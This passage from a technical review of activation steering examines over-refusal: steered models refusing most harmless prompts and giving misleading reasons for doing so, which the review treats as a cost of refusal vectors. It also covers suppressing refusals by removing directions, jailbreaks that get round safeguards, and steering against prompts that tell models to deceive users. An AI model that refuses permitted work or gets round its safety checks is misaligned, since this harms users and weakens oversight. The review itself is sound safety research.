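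A helpline that abstains 96% of the time is useless, but the same direction can also be used to detect unanswerable questions. The researchers measured how far each question's activation lay along the direction and classified the question as unanswerable if the value exceeded a cut-off. On datasets other than the one used to build the detector, the share of unanswerable questions it detected fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for a trained classifier. It also detected questions that are unanswerable for other reasons, such as being subjective. However, the best cut-off differed between datasets, so an operator would have to reset it for each new collection of documents.

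### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two of these grounds more closely. The researchers wrote 213 sets of four prompts. A template such as "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" can take a target that doesn't exist, which the model can't know about, or a real and sensitive one, which it shouldn't help with. Each of these two prompts has a control with a harmless, answerable target. The researchers kept only sets on which all six models refused the first two prompts and answered both controls. The six were three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and a version of each trained further on both kinds of refusal.

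For each kind of refusal, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on the controls from the average on the refused prompts. The two directions were most alike at a layer a quarter to halfway through the network, where their cosine similarity was between 0.70 and 0.79. At a similarity of 0.75, about 88% of each direction's squared length lies along the line midway between them.

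This is much more overlap than the 0.19 in Qwen3-4B. Part of the gap comes from reporting the layer with the highest similarity, and the models differ too, but the choice of prompts probably matters more. Son and colleagues used only prompts that the models refused, but Itai and colleagues sorted prompts by whether the model *should* abstain, and the unsteered model answered some that it should have declined. A direction built from actual refusals will contain the decision to refuse, whereas one built from prompts that deserve an abstention may mostly contain the difference between real and invented names. Building a vector from the model's own refusals therefore risks more spill, although such a vector may control refusal more strongly.

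The overlap was again uneven. A classifier trained to distinguish safety refusals from their controls was right on 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts. A classifier trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would get 50%. Safety refusals seem to rely mostly on the component that both kinds of refusal share, while knowledge refusals seem to involve more that is specific to them.

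Along a direction specific to knowledge refusals, both kinds of refusal stayed near zero through most of the network and separated only in the final layers. When Son and colleagues converted the final-layer directions into words, the shared part favoured "sorry" and "regret" over "yes" and "sure", while the differing part contrasted "presently" and "based" with "illegal" and "privacy". They call this pattern "commit-then-specify", in which the model selects refusal first and the grounds for it later.

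Adding either direction to prompts the models would normally answer generally made them refuse more. The increase was large in the further-trained Llama, moderate in Qwen and small in Gemma. In an example using one pair of prompts, adding only the part specific to knowledge made the model attribute its refusal to a lack of information, while adding only the part specific to safety made it cite rules and harm. A larger comparison supports this result.

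### Eleven directions and one trade-off

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* extends the comparison to eleven categories. They include hate speech, help with crimes, unqualified professional advice, incomplete requests, requests for things the model can't do, and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Why did you hit me?". The researchers built a direction for each category from 32 prompts that should be declined and 32 harmless ones.

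In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost at right angles. Repeating the procedure within a category with different prompts gave similarities of about 0.96 or more, so the differences between categories aren't sampling noise. If anything, the similarities between categories are too high, because ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, and subtracting the same average from each makes them more alike.

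The researchers then steered along each direction and measured refusals on 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 harmless ones. The table shows results for four directions in Gemma. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of should-refuse prompts that the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused.

| Direction built from | Strength 10 | Strength 30 | Strength 60 | Strength 100 |
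|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that treat the model as a person | 95 / 24 | 95 / 38 | 100 / 66 | 100 / 97 |
| Incomplete requests | 94 / 20 | 92 / 38 | 94 / 47 | 98 / 88 |
| General harmful requests | 95 / 25 | 97 / 59 | 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Unqualified advice | 94 / 29 | 98 / 82 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Refusal and over-refusal rates rise together along every row, and by a strength of 100 the model refuses almost everything. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly. At the chosen strengths, ten of the eleven directions pushed both rates to at least 85%.

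Going from 10 to 30 along the advice direction adds only 4 refusals per 100 prompts that should be refused, but 53 per 100 harmless ones. If the two kinds of prompt were equally common, the change would be worthwhile only if helping with one harmful request did more than 13 times as much damage as wrongly refusing one harmless request. If one request in 100 were harmful, the ratio would have to exceed about 1,300. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the test set is deliberately full of difficult prompts.

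The table is safe to use for comparing steering strengths from 10 upwards, but not for measuring the side effects of raising it from zero to 10. The researchers chose test prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each kind. At a strength of 10, however, it refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless ones, and adding a refusal vector shouldn't make a model refuse less.

#### Why the directions differ at moderate strength

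At a steering strength of 30, the four directions built from incomplete, indeterminate or unsupported requests and from questions that treat the model as a person led to over-refusal rates of 38% to 40%, compared with 56% to 82% for the seven safety-related directions. Less over-refusal does not necessarily make the first group a better control.

But at a strength of 60, the same four directions gave over-refusal of 47% to 71%, close to what the others gave at 30, with similar rates of correct refusal. They seem to produce much the same tradeoff between correct refusal and over-refusal, but need about twice the strength. This would happen if each direction acted mainly through a shared component and the non-safety directions contained less of it.

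A constant vector has to produce a curve like this because it works like a change of threshold, as the boost to confidence does. If a model refuses any request that scores above 5 on a shared scale and steering adds 2 to every score, it will now refuse a harmful request at 4 but also a harmless one at 3.5. The ranking stays the same, so if the model wrongly scores a harmless request above a harmful one, it can't refuse the harmful one without refusing both. Reducing both kinds of error requires information about the individual request, which gated methods try to use.

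#### The reason a steered model gives

The choice of direction affected the reason given for refusing more than the rate of refusal. Gemma was asked how to steal money from an old lady. When steered with the direction for questions that treat it as a person, it replied that it was an AI and not capable of stealing. When steered with the direction for incomplete requests, it said it didn't understand and asked for more context.

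The researchers classified the replies to 25 prompts for each direction. In Gemma, the direction for questions about the model as a person always produced refusals based on the model's limits, and the direction for incomplete requests mostly produced claims not to understand (76%). The safety-related directions mostly produced appeals to safety or ethics. In Llama, the replies matched the directions less closely, and even the direction for questions about the model as a person most often produced replies about safety.

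A refusal that gives a misleading reason can cause practical problems. Someone who asks for help with a theft and is told that the request is unclear will probably rephrase it. A helpline that uses a model steered with a safety direction could tell a caller that an ordinary question about painkillers is unethical. Operators therefore need to check the reasons given in refusals as well as count the refusals.

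The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to explore how different directions can have the same effect. For each category, they averaged the decoder directions of the ten features that best separated refused prompts from answered ones. Steering with this average produced the same joint rise in refusal and over-refusal, while random features had much weaker effects. Of the 1,000 features most associated with refusal in each category, between 878 and 893 were shared by all eleven categories, depending on the layer. Lists that long probably include many features only slightly connected to refusal, so it is uncertain how many of the shared features are closely tied to it.

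### Inducing refusal and suppressing it

The number of directions needed to control refusal depends on whether the operator wants to cause refusals or stop them, and on what triggers them. Wang and colleagues call a behaviour one-dimensional if a single direction can both induce and suppress it, and adding more directions contributes almost nothing. They tested one, two, three and five directions at a time in Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and counted an attempt as successful only if the reply stayed coherent.

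Refusal of harmful requests met this definition. A single direction was enough to make the models refuse harmless requests and to suppress most refusals of harmful ones. Different ways of summarising the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts gave different directions that worked about equally well.

Removing directions did not cleanly suppress refusals made for reasons other than harm. The study told models to refuse every request and found the directions by comparing refusing and helpful replies to the same harmless questions. In Llama, the ability to induce refusal levelled off at about three directions, but removing even five did not suppress refusal. In Qwen, removing directions reduced refusals but also made the text incoherent. The direction for harmful requests barely affected these instructed refusals.

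This doesn't prove that instructed refusal needs more than five dimensions. The researchers read the activations for instructed refusal at the end of the reply, after the model had refused, but read those for harmful requests before the reply began. So the directions they found for instructed refusal may represent having refused rather than deciding to refuse. The instruction also stays in the prompt, where every later layer can attend to it again. Encouragingly for operators, losing the direction for harmful requests need not disable limits set in the prompt.

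Suppressing refusals also looks harder when one direction has to cover many categories. Removing any one of the eleven directions from Gemma stopped only 0% to 14% of refusals across a pool of all categories, while removing a direction estimated from all the categories together stopped most of them. In another test from the same study, removing the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals but left 30% to 50% of the others in place. The two tests are hard to reconcile, but both show that a direction from one category can miss refusals in another.

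#### Different vectors, one route

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises two further challenges to the idea of a single refusal direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions, each containing infinitely many that can control refusal. Jiachen Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A model can still represent a request as harmful after it stops refusing because of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safeguards. A monitor that reads the harmfulness direction might therefore still raise an alarm.

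Different refusal directions may still work through the same mechanism. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) made refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B by difference in means and by two kinds of training. The vectors had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42. For each vector, about a tenth of the connections between the model's components was enough to preserve at least 85% of the steering effect.

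These sets were nearly the same for all three vectors, overlapping by about 90% or more when the researchers compared smaller sets with larger ones. Connections found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, whereas a random set twice as large carried less than 10%. When the researchers fixed how much each token attended to every other token, steering lost only about 9% of its effect, so the vectors mainly changed the information that attention passed along and hardly affected which tokens it came from.

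Different refusal vectors thus seem to trigger largely the same mechanism, at least for refusing harmful requests. An operator who swaps one for another probably won't see a very different balance of benefits and harms.

### The "unknown entity" feature

All of these experiments show that an edit changes behaviour. They don't establish that the model normally produces the behaviour in the same way, though a readable label on the direction can make this seem likely. A feature for "unknown entity" is a good test of that inference.

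In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that a model represents whether it can recall facts about an entity. They prompted Gemma 2 2B to complete facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong. They then searched a sparse autoencoder for features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name, across all four types. They found one feature that activates on known entities and another that activates on unknown ones.

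Steering seemed to confirm the features' labels. Adding the unknown-entity feature made the chat version of the model decline almost all questions about unknown entities, and could make it decline questions about known ones. Adding the known-entity feature made it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These results suggested a simple mechanism in which the model abstains when it doesn't recognise a name.

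Che and Li tested that explanation in *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (October 2026). They first repeated the steering on 400 questions about unknown entities, and abstentions rose from 132 to 316. The original study's cruder rule, which looks for set phrases, would have counted 369 abstentions after steering. By either count, the feature gives strong control over abstention.

But steering had pushed the feature far beyond its normal values. On 400 other questions from the same pool, its typical unedited reading at the last token of the name was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7, while steering raised it to about 118. The researchers therefore set it to chosen values at that one token:

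| Value of the feature | Abstentions out of 400 |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 148 |
| 15.5, near the top of its natural range | 154 |
| 117.8, the value that steering reaches | 196 |

The change at the natural value, 1.5 percentage points, is too small to distinguish from zero. Even the extreme value added only 48 abstentions, compared with 184 in the steering experiment, probably because steering also added the vector at every later token of the prompt. If so, most of the original effect came from tokens where the feature wasn't marking a name.

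### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li propose three tests of whether a model uses a feature, all using values the feature takes naturally. They start with pairs of similar questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Across 148 pairs, Gemma abstained on 41 more of the unknown-entity questions than the known-entity ones. A feature that explains abstention should account for that gap.

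Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown-entity question into the run on the known-entity question. The score is

(abstentions after the copy − abstentions before) / natural gap

A score of 1 means the feature's natural value is enough to produce the whole difference. The removal test copies the value the other way and measures how much of the difference disappears, which indicates whether the model depends on the feature. In the rescue test, the researchers edit an earlier layer so that the model abstains less, then leave that edit in place and restore the feature to its original value at a later layer. The rescue score is the share of lost abstentions that return.

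Removal and rescue tests can validly give different results. If either of two signals is enough to make a model abstain, removing one changes nothing, but restoring one after both have been disrupted brings the abstention back. If the model needs both signals, removing one stops it from abstaining, but restoring only one doesn't bring the abstention back. Che and Li therefore use the larger of the two scores to measure how much the model uses a feature.

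| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |
| Known–unknown difference in means, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Known–unknown difference in means, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for singular and plural verbs, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

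For the unknown-entity feature, the scores amount to about five questions for installation and three for removal, and neither is clearly different from zero. The tests can give high scores when a set of features carries a behaviour, as they do for the grammar features.

Results for the two difference-in-means directions are more mixed. In Llama, installing the natural value reproduces most of the gap, but removing it barely changes the gap, so the model probably has other ways of producing the same abstention. In Gemma, removing the direction eliminates more than half of the gap, but installing it isn't enough to create one. Success at turning such a direction up is therefore poor evidence that turning it down will work, and vice versa.

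The known-entity feature failed another natural test. Gemma's accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher on questions that used an entity's common name, such as *Battlefield Play4Free*, than on questions that used a rare one, such as *BFP4F*. Copying the whole activation from the common-name version into the rare-name version recovered 10.6 of those points, while copying only the feature's value recovered none. The activation at that token contained the relevant knowledge, but the known-entity feature didn't carry it.

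Steering refusal worked better than steering entity recognition. Che and Li built a direction from prompts that told Gemma either to answer or to refuse. Setting this direction to its normal refusing level at a single token and layer raised refusals by 29 percentage points. Setting it to its normal answering level at the same place lowered refusals by only 6 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45 points. A change at one token and layer can start a refusal, but the rest of the network can often sustain a refusal when the signal is changed in only one place.

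### Trusting a control by its label

If adding a vector produces the right number of abstentions, an operator might reasonably not care whether the model uses the same mechanism on its own. Che and Li's results don't show that the unknown-entity vector fails as a control, since adding it raised abstention a great deal.

The label matters when the operator relies on it to predict untested behavior. "Unknown entity" suggests that the vector will make the helpline decline questions about unfamiliar medicines but still answer questions about aspirin. All 400 questions in the steering experiment were about unknown entities, so the rise to 316 doesn't show how many answers about known ones would be lost. The original study found that steering can suppress those answers too, so a test of the control needs both kinds of question.

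It also needs to use the strength and token positions planned for deployment. Setting the feature to nearly four times its highest natural value puts the model in a state that ordinary prompts didn't produce, so its behaviour on questions about films may not predict its behaviour on questions about medicines. Keeping the feature within its natural range would avoid that problem, but in this case it would remove almost all of the control.

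## Setting the strength and limiting it to the right inputs

An operator with an abstention vector still has to choose its strength, the number that multiplies it, and can't copy that number from another study. Zhu and colleagues steered risk-taking in Gemma 2 9B at strengths of up to 900, while Itai and colleagues steered abstention in Qwen3-4B at 16, both with vectors of length one. Kumaran and colleagues went no higher than 2 in Gemma 3 27B, but their vector was 3% as long as a typical activation. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) left a refusal vector at its natural length and used a strength of 1.5 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5 in Qwen2.5 7B. None of these numbers is enough on its own to tell whether the steering was weak or strong.

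### Measuring strength against the activation

Most current models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before each attention and MLP step, so those steps respond mainly to its direction. The same steering vector changes that direction less when it is added to a longer activation. For example, a vector of length 16 added at right angles turns an activation of length 40 by about 22 degrees, but turns an activation of length 400 by only about 2 degrees.

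*Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) shows that even within one model, activations grow roughly exponentially in length from layer to layer, so a strength that wrecks the text at an early layer may do almost nothing at a late one. Setting the strength as a fraction of the typical activation length at the steered layer removes this problem. If the steering vector is at right angles to the activation, the strongest setting in the Gemma confidence experiment, 6% of the activation's length, turns the activation by about 3 degrees. The strongest setting that Miao and Ungar used on stated confidence, 75%, turns it by about 37 degrees.

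Steering strength can also be measured against the gap between the average activations of the two sets of inputs that produced the vector. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) scales its vector so that a strength of 1 moves an activation from one average to the other. The share of activation length indicates how much an edit disturbs the model, while the gap indicates whether the edit goes beyond anything the model does naturally, as the edit to the "unknown entity" feature did. A study should report both measures, along with the layers and tokens it steers, because adding a vector at ten layers can shift activations up to ten times as far as adding it at one.

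Vu and Nguyen replace the steering strength with an angle. They rotate each activation to a chosen position in a fixed plane that contains the refusal direction, leaving its length unchanged. When asked to create a hoax website, Qwen2.5 7B refused at 20 degrees, described a fictional example at 100 and complied at 200. At 300 degrees it objected again and offered to help with an honest site. An angle means the same thing at every layer, but the operator still has to find out how the model behaves at each angle.

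### Running a dose curve

To draw a dose curve, the operator picks several layers and tests a range of strengths at each, including zero and some negative values. The model answers the same questions at every setting, and the operator records its abstention and over-abstention rates, its accuracy when answering, and how many replies break down into repetition or nonsense. The operator should count broken replies separately, because a judge that checks only for refusals may count gibberish as an answer.

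As the steering strength increases, the vector typically has little effect at first, then there is a usable range, and then the model collapses. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested strengths from 1 to 20 on various personas. Most traits peaked at low to moderate strengths and then faded. Only a minority, mostly related to formatting and style, benefited from stronger steering. Coherence fell from the lowest strengths onward and approached zero, so an operator has to decide how much damage is acceptable.

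Much of the collapse happens because adding a large steering vector makes activations from different prompts point in almost the same direction. For example, the activations (2, 1, 6) and (0, 2, 3) have a cosine similarity of 0.87. Adding 100 units along (0.6, 0.8, 0) changes them to (62, 81, 6) and (60, 82, 3), which have a similarity above 0.999. After the model rescales them, later layers receive almost the same input for both prompts and can hardly respond to what each user asked. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the end state, where the output no longer depends on the prompt or a few tokens take nearly all the probability. It recommends finding the largest strength before clear breakdown and searching only below it.

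The operator needs a rule for choosing a strength within that range. Herbster and colleagues choose the setting that produces the strongest target trait while keeping at least 90% of normal coherence. A helpline could also cap over-abstention, or it could score each setting using the helpline's own penalty for wrong answers and count broken replies as wrong. The best strength is often moderate, as it was for calibration in the two 3-billion-parameter models.

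The chosen setting has to be checked on new questions, because the best of many settings scores highest partly by luck. Kwon and colleagues picked their strengths for Llama from nine combinations by comparing averages over the same four benchmarks they use for their main results. In *Dr. No*, a method for steering abstention, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) chose theirs on separate validation data and then kept them fixed. Their best setting was a strength of 5 at layer 24 for one set of questions about images, and a strength of 2 at layer 16 for another. An operator whose users start asking different questions should therefore test the settings again.

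### Inputs that move the wrong way

A dose curve averages over questions, so it can hide the fact that a vector has the opposite of its intended effect on some of them. Suppose a vector meant to increase abstention raises the chance of abstaining by 30 percentage points on 60 questions and lowers it by 20 on another 40. The average rise is 10 points, which looks like the effect of a good vector at too low a strength. Increasing the strength would probably lower the chance of abstaining even further on the 40 questions.

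*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) showed that, in many of its datasets, steering moved almost half of the inputs in the opposite direction from the one intended. Some of the variation between inputs came from irrelevant features of the prompts, and many behaviours hardly responded to steering. Researchers had mostly reported averages until then, so some published vectors may have been less reliable than they seemed.

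Even when steering changes responses in the intended direction, different inputs can need very different strengths. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) steered two 8-billion-parameter models, Tülu 3 and Llama 3.1, at every whole-number strength up to 12, using refusal vectors of length one. For each prompt, they recorded the lowest strength that changed the response while keeping the text coherent. In Tülu, the typical strength needed to cause a refusal was 5 for ordinary requests, 3 for the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in the XSTest benchmark, and 1 for similar prompts from OR-Bench. At a fixed strength of 3, the model would still answer most ordinary requests but refuse many harmless ones that sound risky.

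### What predicts a reliable vector

Two measurements taken before steering help predict how well a vector will work. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* proposed both. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), which studies whether effects found in chat carry over to agents, defines both measurements.

The first is how closely the individual examples align with the vector. It is measured by taking the difference in activations for each matched pair of prompts and averaging the cosine similarity between these differences and the final vector, which is their mean. If two pairs have differences of (4, 3) and (4, −3), the mean is (4, 0), and each difference has a similarity of 0.8 with it. If the differences are (1, 5) and (1, −5), the mean is (1, 0), and the similarity is only 0.2 because the mean points in a very different direction from both.

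The other measurement is how well the vector separates the two sets, calculated as the distance between their averages along the vector divided by the spread within each set. When the sets overlap heavily, a prompt the model answers and one it declines can have the same position along the vector, so steering by a fixed amount will have mixed results.

The choice of examples can matter more than the method. Bodin and colleagues built refusal vectors by difference in means from seven safety datasets, using 256 examples from each. They measured the share of prompts for which each vector could cause a refusal at some strength, and the share for which it could remove one, then averaged the two. This measure is generous because the strength can be chosen separately for each prompt. In Tülu, the scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.99.

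One proposal is to build vectors from a model's own fine-tuning data, since that data taught the model when to refuse. In Tülu, the three datasets it had trained on beat the other four by about 0.07 on average. But the same three led by 0.09 in Llama, which isn't known to have trained on any of the seven. If the benefit came from familiarity with the data, the lead should have been larger in Tülu, so these datasets probably just contain better contrasts.

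A poor selection of examples can greatly lower the score. When the researchers chose the examples that one statistical test rated most likely to be in Llama's training data, the score was 0.49, compared with about 0.94 for random selections of the same size. Broken text ruled out 41% of prompts instead of 4%.

### Steering only when a condition is met

Since a constant vector works like a change of threshold, reducing both kinds of error means steering some inputs and leaving others alone:

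h′ = h + g × αv

Here g is a gate, a number computed from the current input. If g is zero, the model runs as normal.

The simplest gate turns steering on or off depending on the prompt. CAST, the method Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) present in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, uses two vectors, one that causes refusal and a "condition vector" that detects the kind of prompt to refuse. They built the condition vector from 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones. As the model reads a prompt, the program measures how closely the activation at one layer lines up with the condition vector, and adds the refusal vector if the similarity is on the chosen side of a threshold. A search over layers and thresholds finds the combination that best separates the harmful training prompts from the harmless ones. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, CAST added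 the refusal vector when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048.

Refusals in this model rose from 19.3% to 83.3% on 450 new harmful prompts, and from 1.0% to 2.4% on 500 new harmless ones. Operators can also combine conditions or reverse them. With a reversed condition, a pharmacy could build a condition vector for health questions and have the model refuse everything else. Restricting a model to one topic works best when the topic is distinctive. Restricting it to hate speech blocked other topics more reliably than restricting it to legal opinions.

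According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the published program checks the condition only while the model reads the prompt, which saves computing time. Steering therefore can't begin if an innocent-looking prompt leads to a harmful reply.

The threshold also limits how much raising the strength can help. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) used CAST to reduce toxic language in small models. Raising the strength didn't help, because CAST didn't apply the vector in most cases, especially in Gemma 2 2B.

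### Setting the strength from two directions

Jailbreaks are hard for a switch like this because they make a harmful request resemble a harmless one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, give each prompt its own strength along two directions:

h′ = h + λ₁ × (refusal vector) + λ₂ × (compliance vector)

The refusal vector is computed by taking the model's activations on harmful prompts it refused and subtracting its activations on harmful prompts it answered. A second direction is computed the same way from harmless prompts it answered minus harmful prompts it answered. Because the model answered both sets, this direction captures harmlessness separately from the decision to refuse. The compliance vector is the part of this second direction that lies along the refusal vector.

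To set λ₁, they took harmful prompts that the model had answered and found how strongly each had to be steered before the model refused it. Prompts further to the compliant side of the refusal direction needed stronger steering, so they fitted a line that predicts the strength from a prompt's position along that direction. They set λ₂ the same way, using harmless prompts that the model had wrongly refused.

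Across seven kinds of jailbreak, Llama 3.1 8B blocked 92% of attacks, up from 38%, and it answered 98% of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts, up from 94%. Gemma 2 9B also improved on both measures. Qwen2.5 7B blocked 92% of attacks, up from 41%, but answered 91% of the harmless prompts, down from 95%.

In Llama, the compliance vector accounts for much of the difference in how attacks and harmless prompts are steered. Prompts from the GCG attack and harmless XSTest prompts received the same average push toward refusal, 0.08, but the average push toward compliance was only 0.01 for the GCG prompts and 0.32 for the harmless ones. Without the compliance vector, Llama still blocked 92% of attacks but answered only 74% of the harmless prompts.

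### A map that leaves harmless prompts alone

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, replace the fixed vector with a matrix Δ that computes a different push from each activation:

h′ = h + λΔh

Δ is chosen so that Δh, where h is the prompt's activation, is close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector for harmful ones. The first requirement is met using the null space of the harmless activations, the set of directions in which those activations have no component.

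Suppose the activations for harmless prompts, such as (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0), always have zero as their third number. The third direction is then their null space. Suppose also that a harmful prompt gives (2, 1, 4) and the refusal vector is (3, 4, 0). If Δ drops the first two numbers and multiplies the third by (0.75, 1, 0), steering adds 4 × (0.75, 1, 0) = (3, 4, 0), the full refusal vector, to the harmful prompt's activation. It adds nothing to the harmless prompts' activations at any strength.

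In practice, the activations of harmless prompts have some component in every direction. Sheng and colleagues treat the directions with the smallest components as empty, so harmless prompts still move slightly. They then fit the rest of the map to harmful prompts. The table compares this method with adding the plain refusal vector to every prompt. The XSTest prompts are harmless but sound risky, and GSM8K contains school maths problems.

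| Model and steering | Attacks blocked | XSTest prompts answered | GSM8K problems right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 48.0% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain vector | 100% | 4.0% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 20.6% | 97.2% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, plain vector | 100% | 71.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaSteer | 97.3% | 95.6% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B, none | 24.7% | 82.0% | 79% |
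| Gemma 2 9B, plain vector | 99.4% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlphaSteer | 98.2% | 79.2% | 79% |

AlphaSteer keeps nearly all of the plain vector's protection and loses one to three points on XSTest. These figures can't be compared directly with AdaSteer's, even though the models and most of the attacks have the same names. Unsteered Qwen blocked one role-play attack 92% of the time in AdaSteer's tests but 25% of the time in AlphaSteer's.

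The protection also covers only harmless prompts similar to those in the sample. In the example, a maths question with the activation (1, 2, 4) would receive the full refusal vector, because no harmless prompt used to build the map had a nonzero value in the third position.

### A gradual gate for abstention

*Dr. No* applies gating to questions a model can't answer, such as one about an object missing from a photograph. Hasanov and colleagues found SAE features that were more active when the model correctly abstained, and others that were more active when it correctly answered. They steer towards the first group and away from the second while the model reads the prompt. The gate is

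g = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u − τ)/T))

where u is the average reading of the abstention features at the last token of the prompt. The researchers set τ halfway between the average readings for abstaining and answering, and T to a quarter of the gap between them. At the two averages, (u − τ)/T is therefore 2 and −2, which gives gates of 0.88 and 0.12. A typical answerable question still receives 12% of the push.

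In LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text, the method raised correct abstention on unanswerable questions from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered accuracy on answerable ones from 37.5% to 31.5%. Whether this is an improvement depends on the mix of questions. If nine in ten are answerable, the method loses 5.4 right answers per 100 questions and gains 1.7 correct abstentions, so it breaks even only if a correct abstention is worth about three right answers. The tradeoff was better on maths problems, where Qwen3.5-2B's correct abstention on unanswerable problems rose from 71.0% to 88.2% and its accuracy on the others fell by only 2.1 points.

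Where the method failed depended largely on the gate's signal. The best single feature separated the two kinds of question almost perfectly in the data used to find it. On new benchmarks, the features worked well when a question didn't fit its image, but poorly when the only problem was that the list lacked the right option. For those questions, withholding answers the model gave low probability worked better than steering. The model got both a question and its unanswerable version right in 41.3% of cases with withholding, 30.2% with steering and 24.6% with neither. Steering also failed to help on questions that require several steps of reasoning, where the gap in the evidence may appear only after the gate has been set.

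### Deciding token by token

Herbster and colleagues decide separately for each token whether to steer it. Their classifier gives a boundary m along the steering direction, and they edit a token only if its position ρ along that direction is below m. One version moves the token to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the boundary by adding 2α(m − ρ) to its position. With m = 2, a target of 5 and α = 1, both versions move a token at −1 to 5. A token at 1.9 moves to 5 under the first version but only to 2.1 under the second. Neither version moves a token at 3.

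They tested this on honesty and compassion, using system prompts that told Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B to deceive or dismiss the user. Both versions, the fixed target and reflection, restored the target behaviour about as well as a constant vector. The constant vector lowered scores on all three tests of general ability and caused the most repetition in long conversations, while reflection did the least harm on both measures. The fixed target lowered general ability only when steering Llama towards honesty. In that case, tokens from neutral text fell near or below the boundary, so the method kept correcting text unrelated to honesty.

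Other methods vary the strength over the course of a reply. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes rules that steer only the first few tokens, let the strength fade, or reduce it when a test push barely changes the model's next-token probabilities. Kwon and colleagues fade out a refusal vector while strengthening a second one meant to make the model suggest a safe alternative. On harmful requests, the share of Llama's replies that offered any alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but the share of those alternatives that were unsafe also rose, from 8.6% to 18.0%, so the number of unsafe alternatives per 100 harmful requests went from about 2 to 13.

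### When the gate opens for the wrong prompt

However well its vector works, a gated method will still steer harmless prompts that its detector mistakes for harmful ones and fail to steer harmful prompts that the detector misses. Kwon and colleagues compared several gated methods on harmless tasks. SafeSwitch uses a classifier trained on the model's internal states, while ALTSTEER's gate opens when the last token's activation points towards refusal on average across layers.

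| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest answered | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K right | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest answered | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 93.6% | 74.6% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 87.6% | 0.4% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 94.4% | 71.8% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| SafeSwitch | 78.8% | 73.8% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| ALTSTEER | 93.6% | 74.3% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

Kwon and colleagues found that CAST's gate treated school maths as harmful. In Sheng and colleagues' test, CAST scored zero on maths in all three models. Rival teams set up CAST in both tests, though Kwon and colleagues used its published search procedure. CAST's original evaluation couldn't have revealed the problem, because its harmless test prompts came from the same collection of general instructions as its harmless training prompts. AdaSteer's original tests contained no maths either, and it also failed on maths in Qwen.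 SafeSwitch handled maths well but blocked many harmless questions that sounded risky.

ALTSTEER's gate is more selective, but it misses about a fifth to a quarter of harmful prompts. It opens when the model is already likely to refuse, so it is better suited to improving refusals than to catching requests the model would otherwise grant. Using one layer instead of all of them made the gate useless in Qwen, because it opened for every prompt.

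A gate can also perform much worse in service than in tests. Lee and colleagues pick the gate with the best F1 score, which counts a missed harmful prompt and a false alarm as equally bad. *PatchBench* (2026) does the same when it tests their method. In the ALTSTEER tests on Llama, about 39% of the prompts were harmful. The gate opened for roughly 2% of the harmless prompts, and 96% of the prompts that opened it were harmful. If only one request in 100 to the pharmacy's helpline were harmful, the same gate would open for 2.1 harmless requests and 0.8 harmful ones per 100, so nearly three-quarters of the requests it opened for would be harmless. An operator can estimate this share before choosing any strength by running the gate on a sample of real requests with the steering switched off.

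## What happens when a steered model acts as an agent

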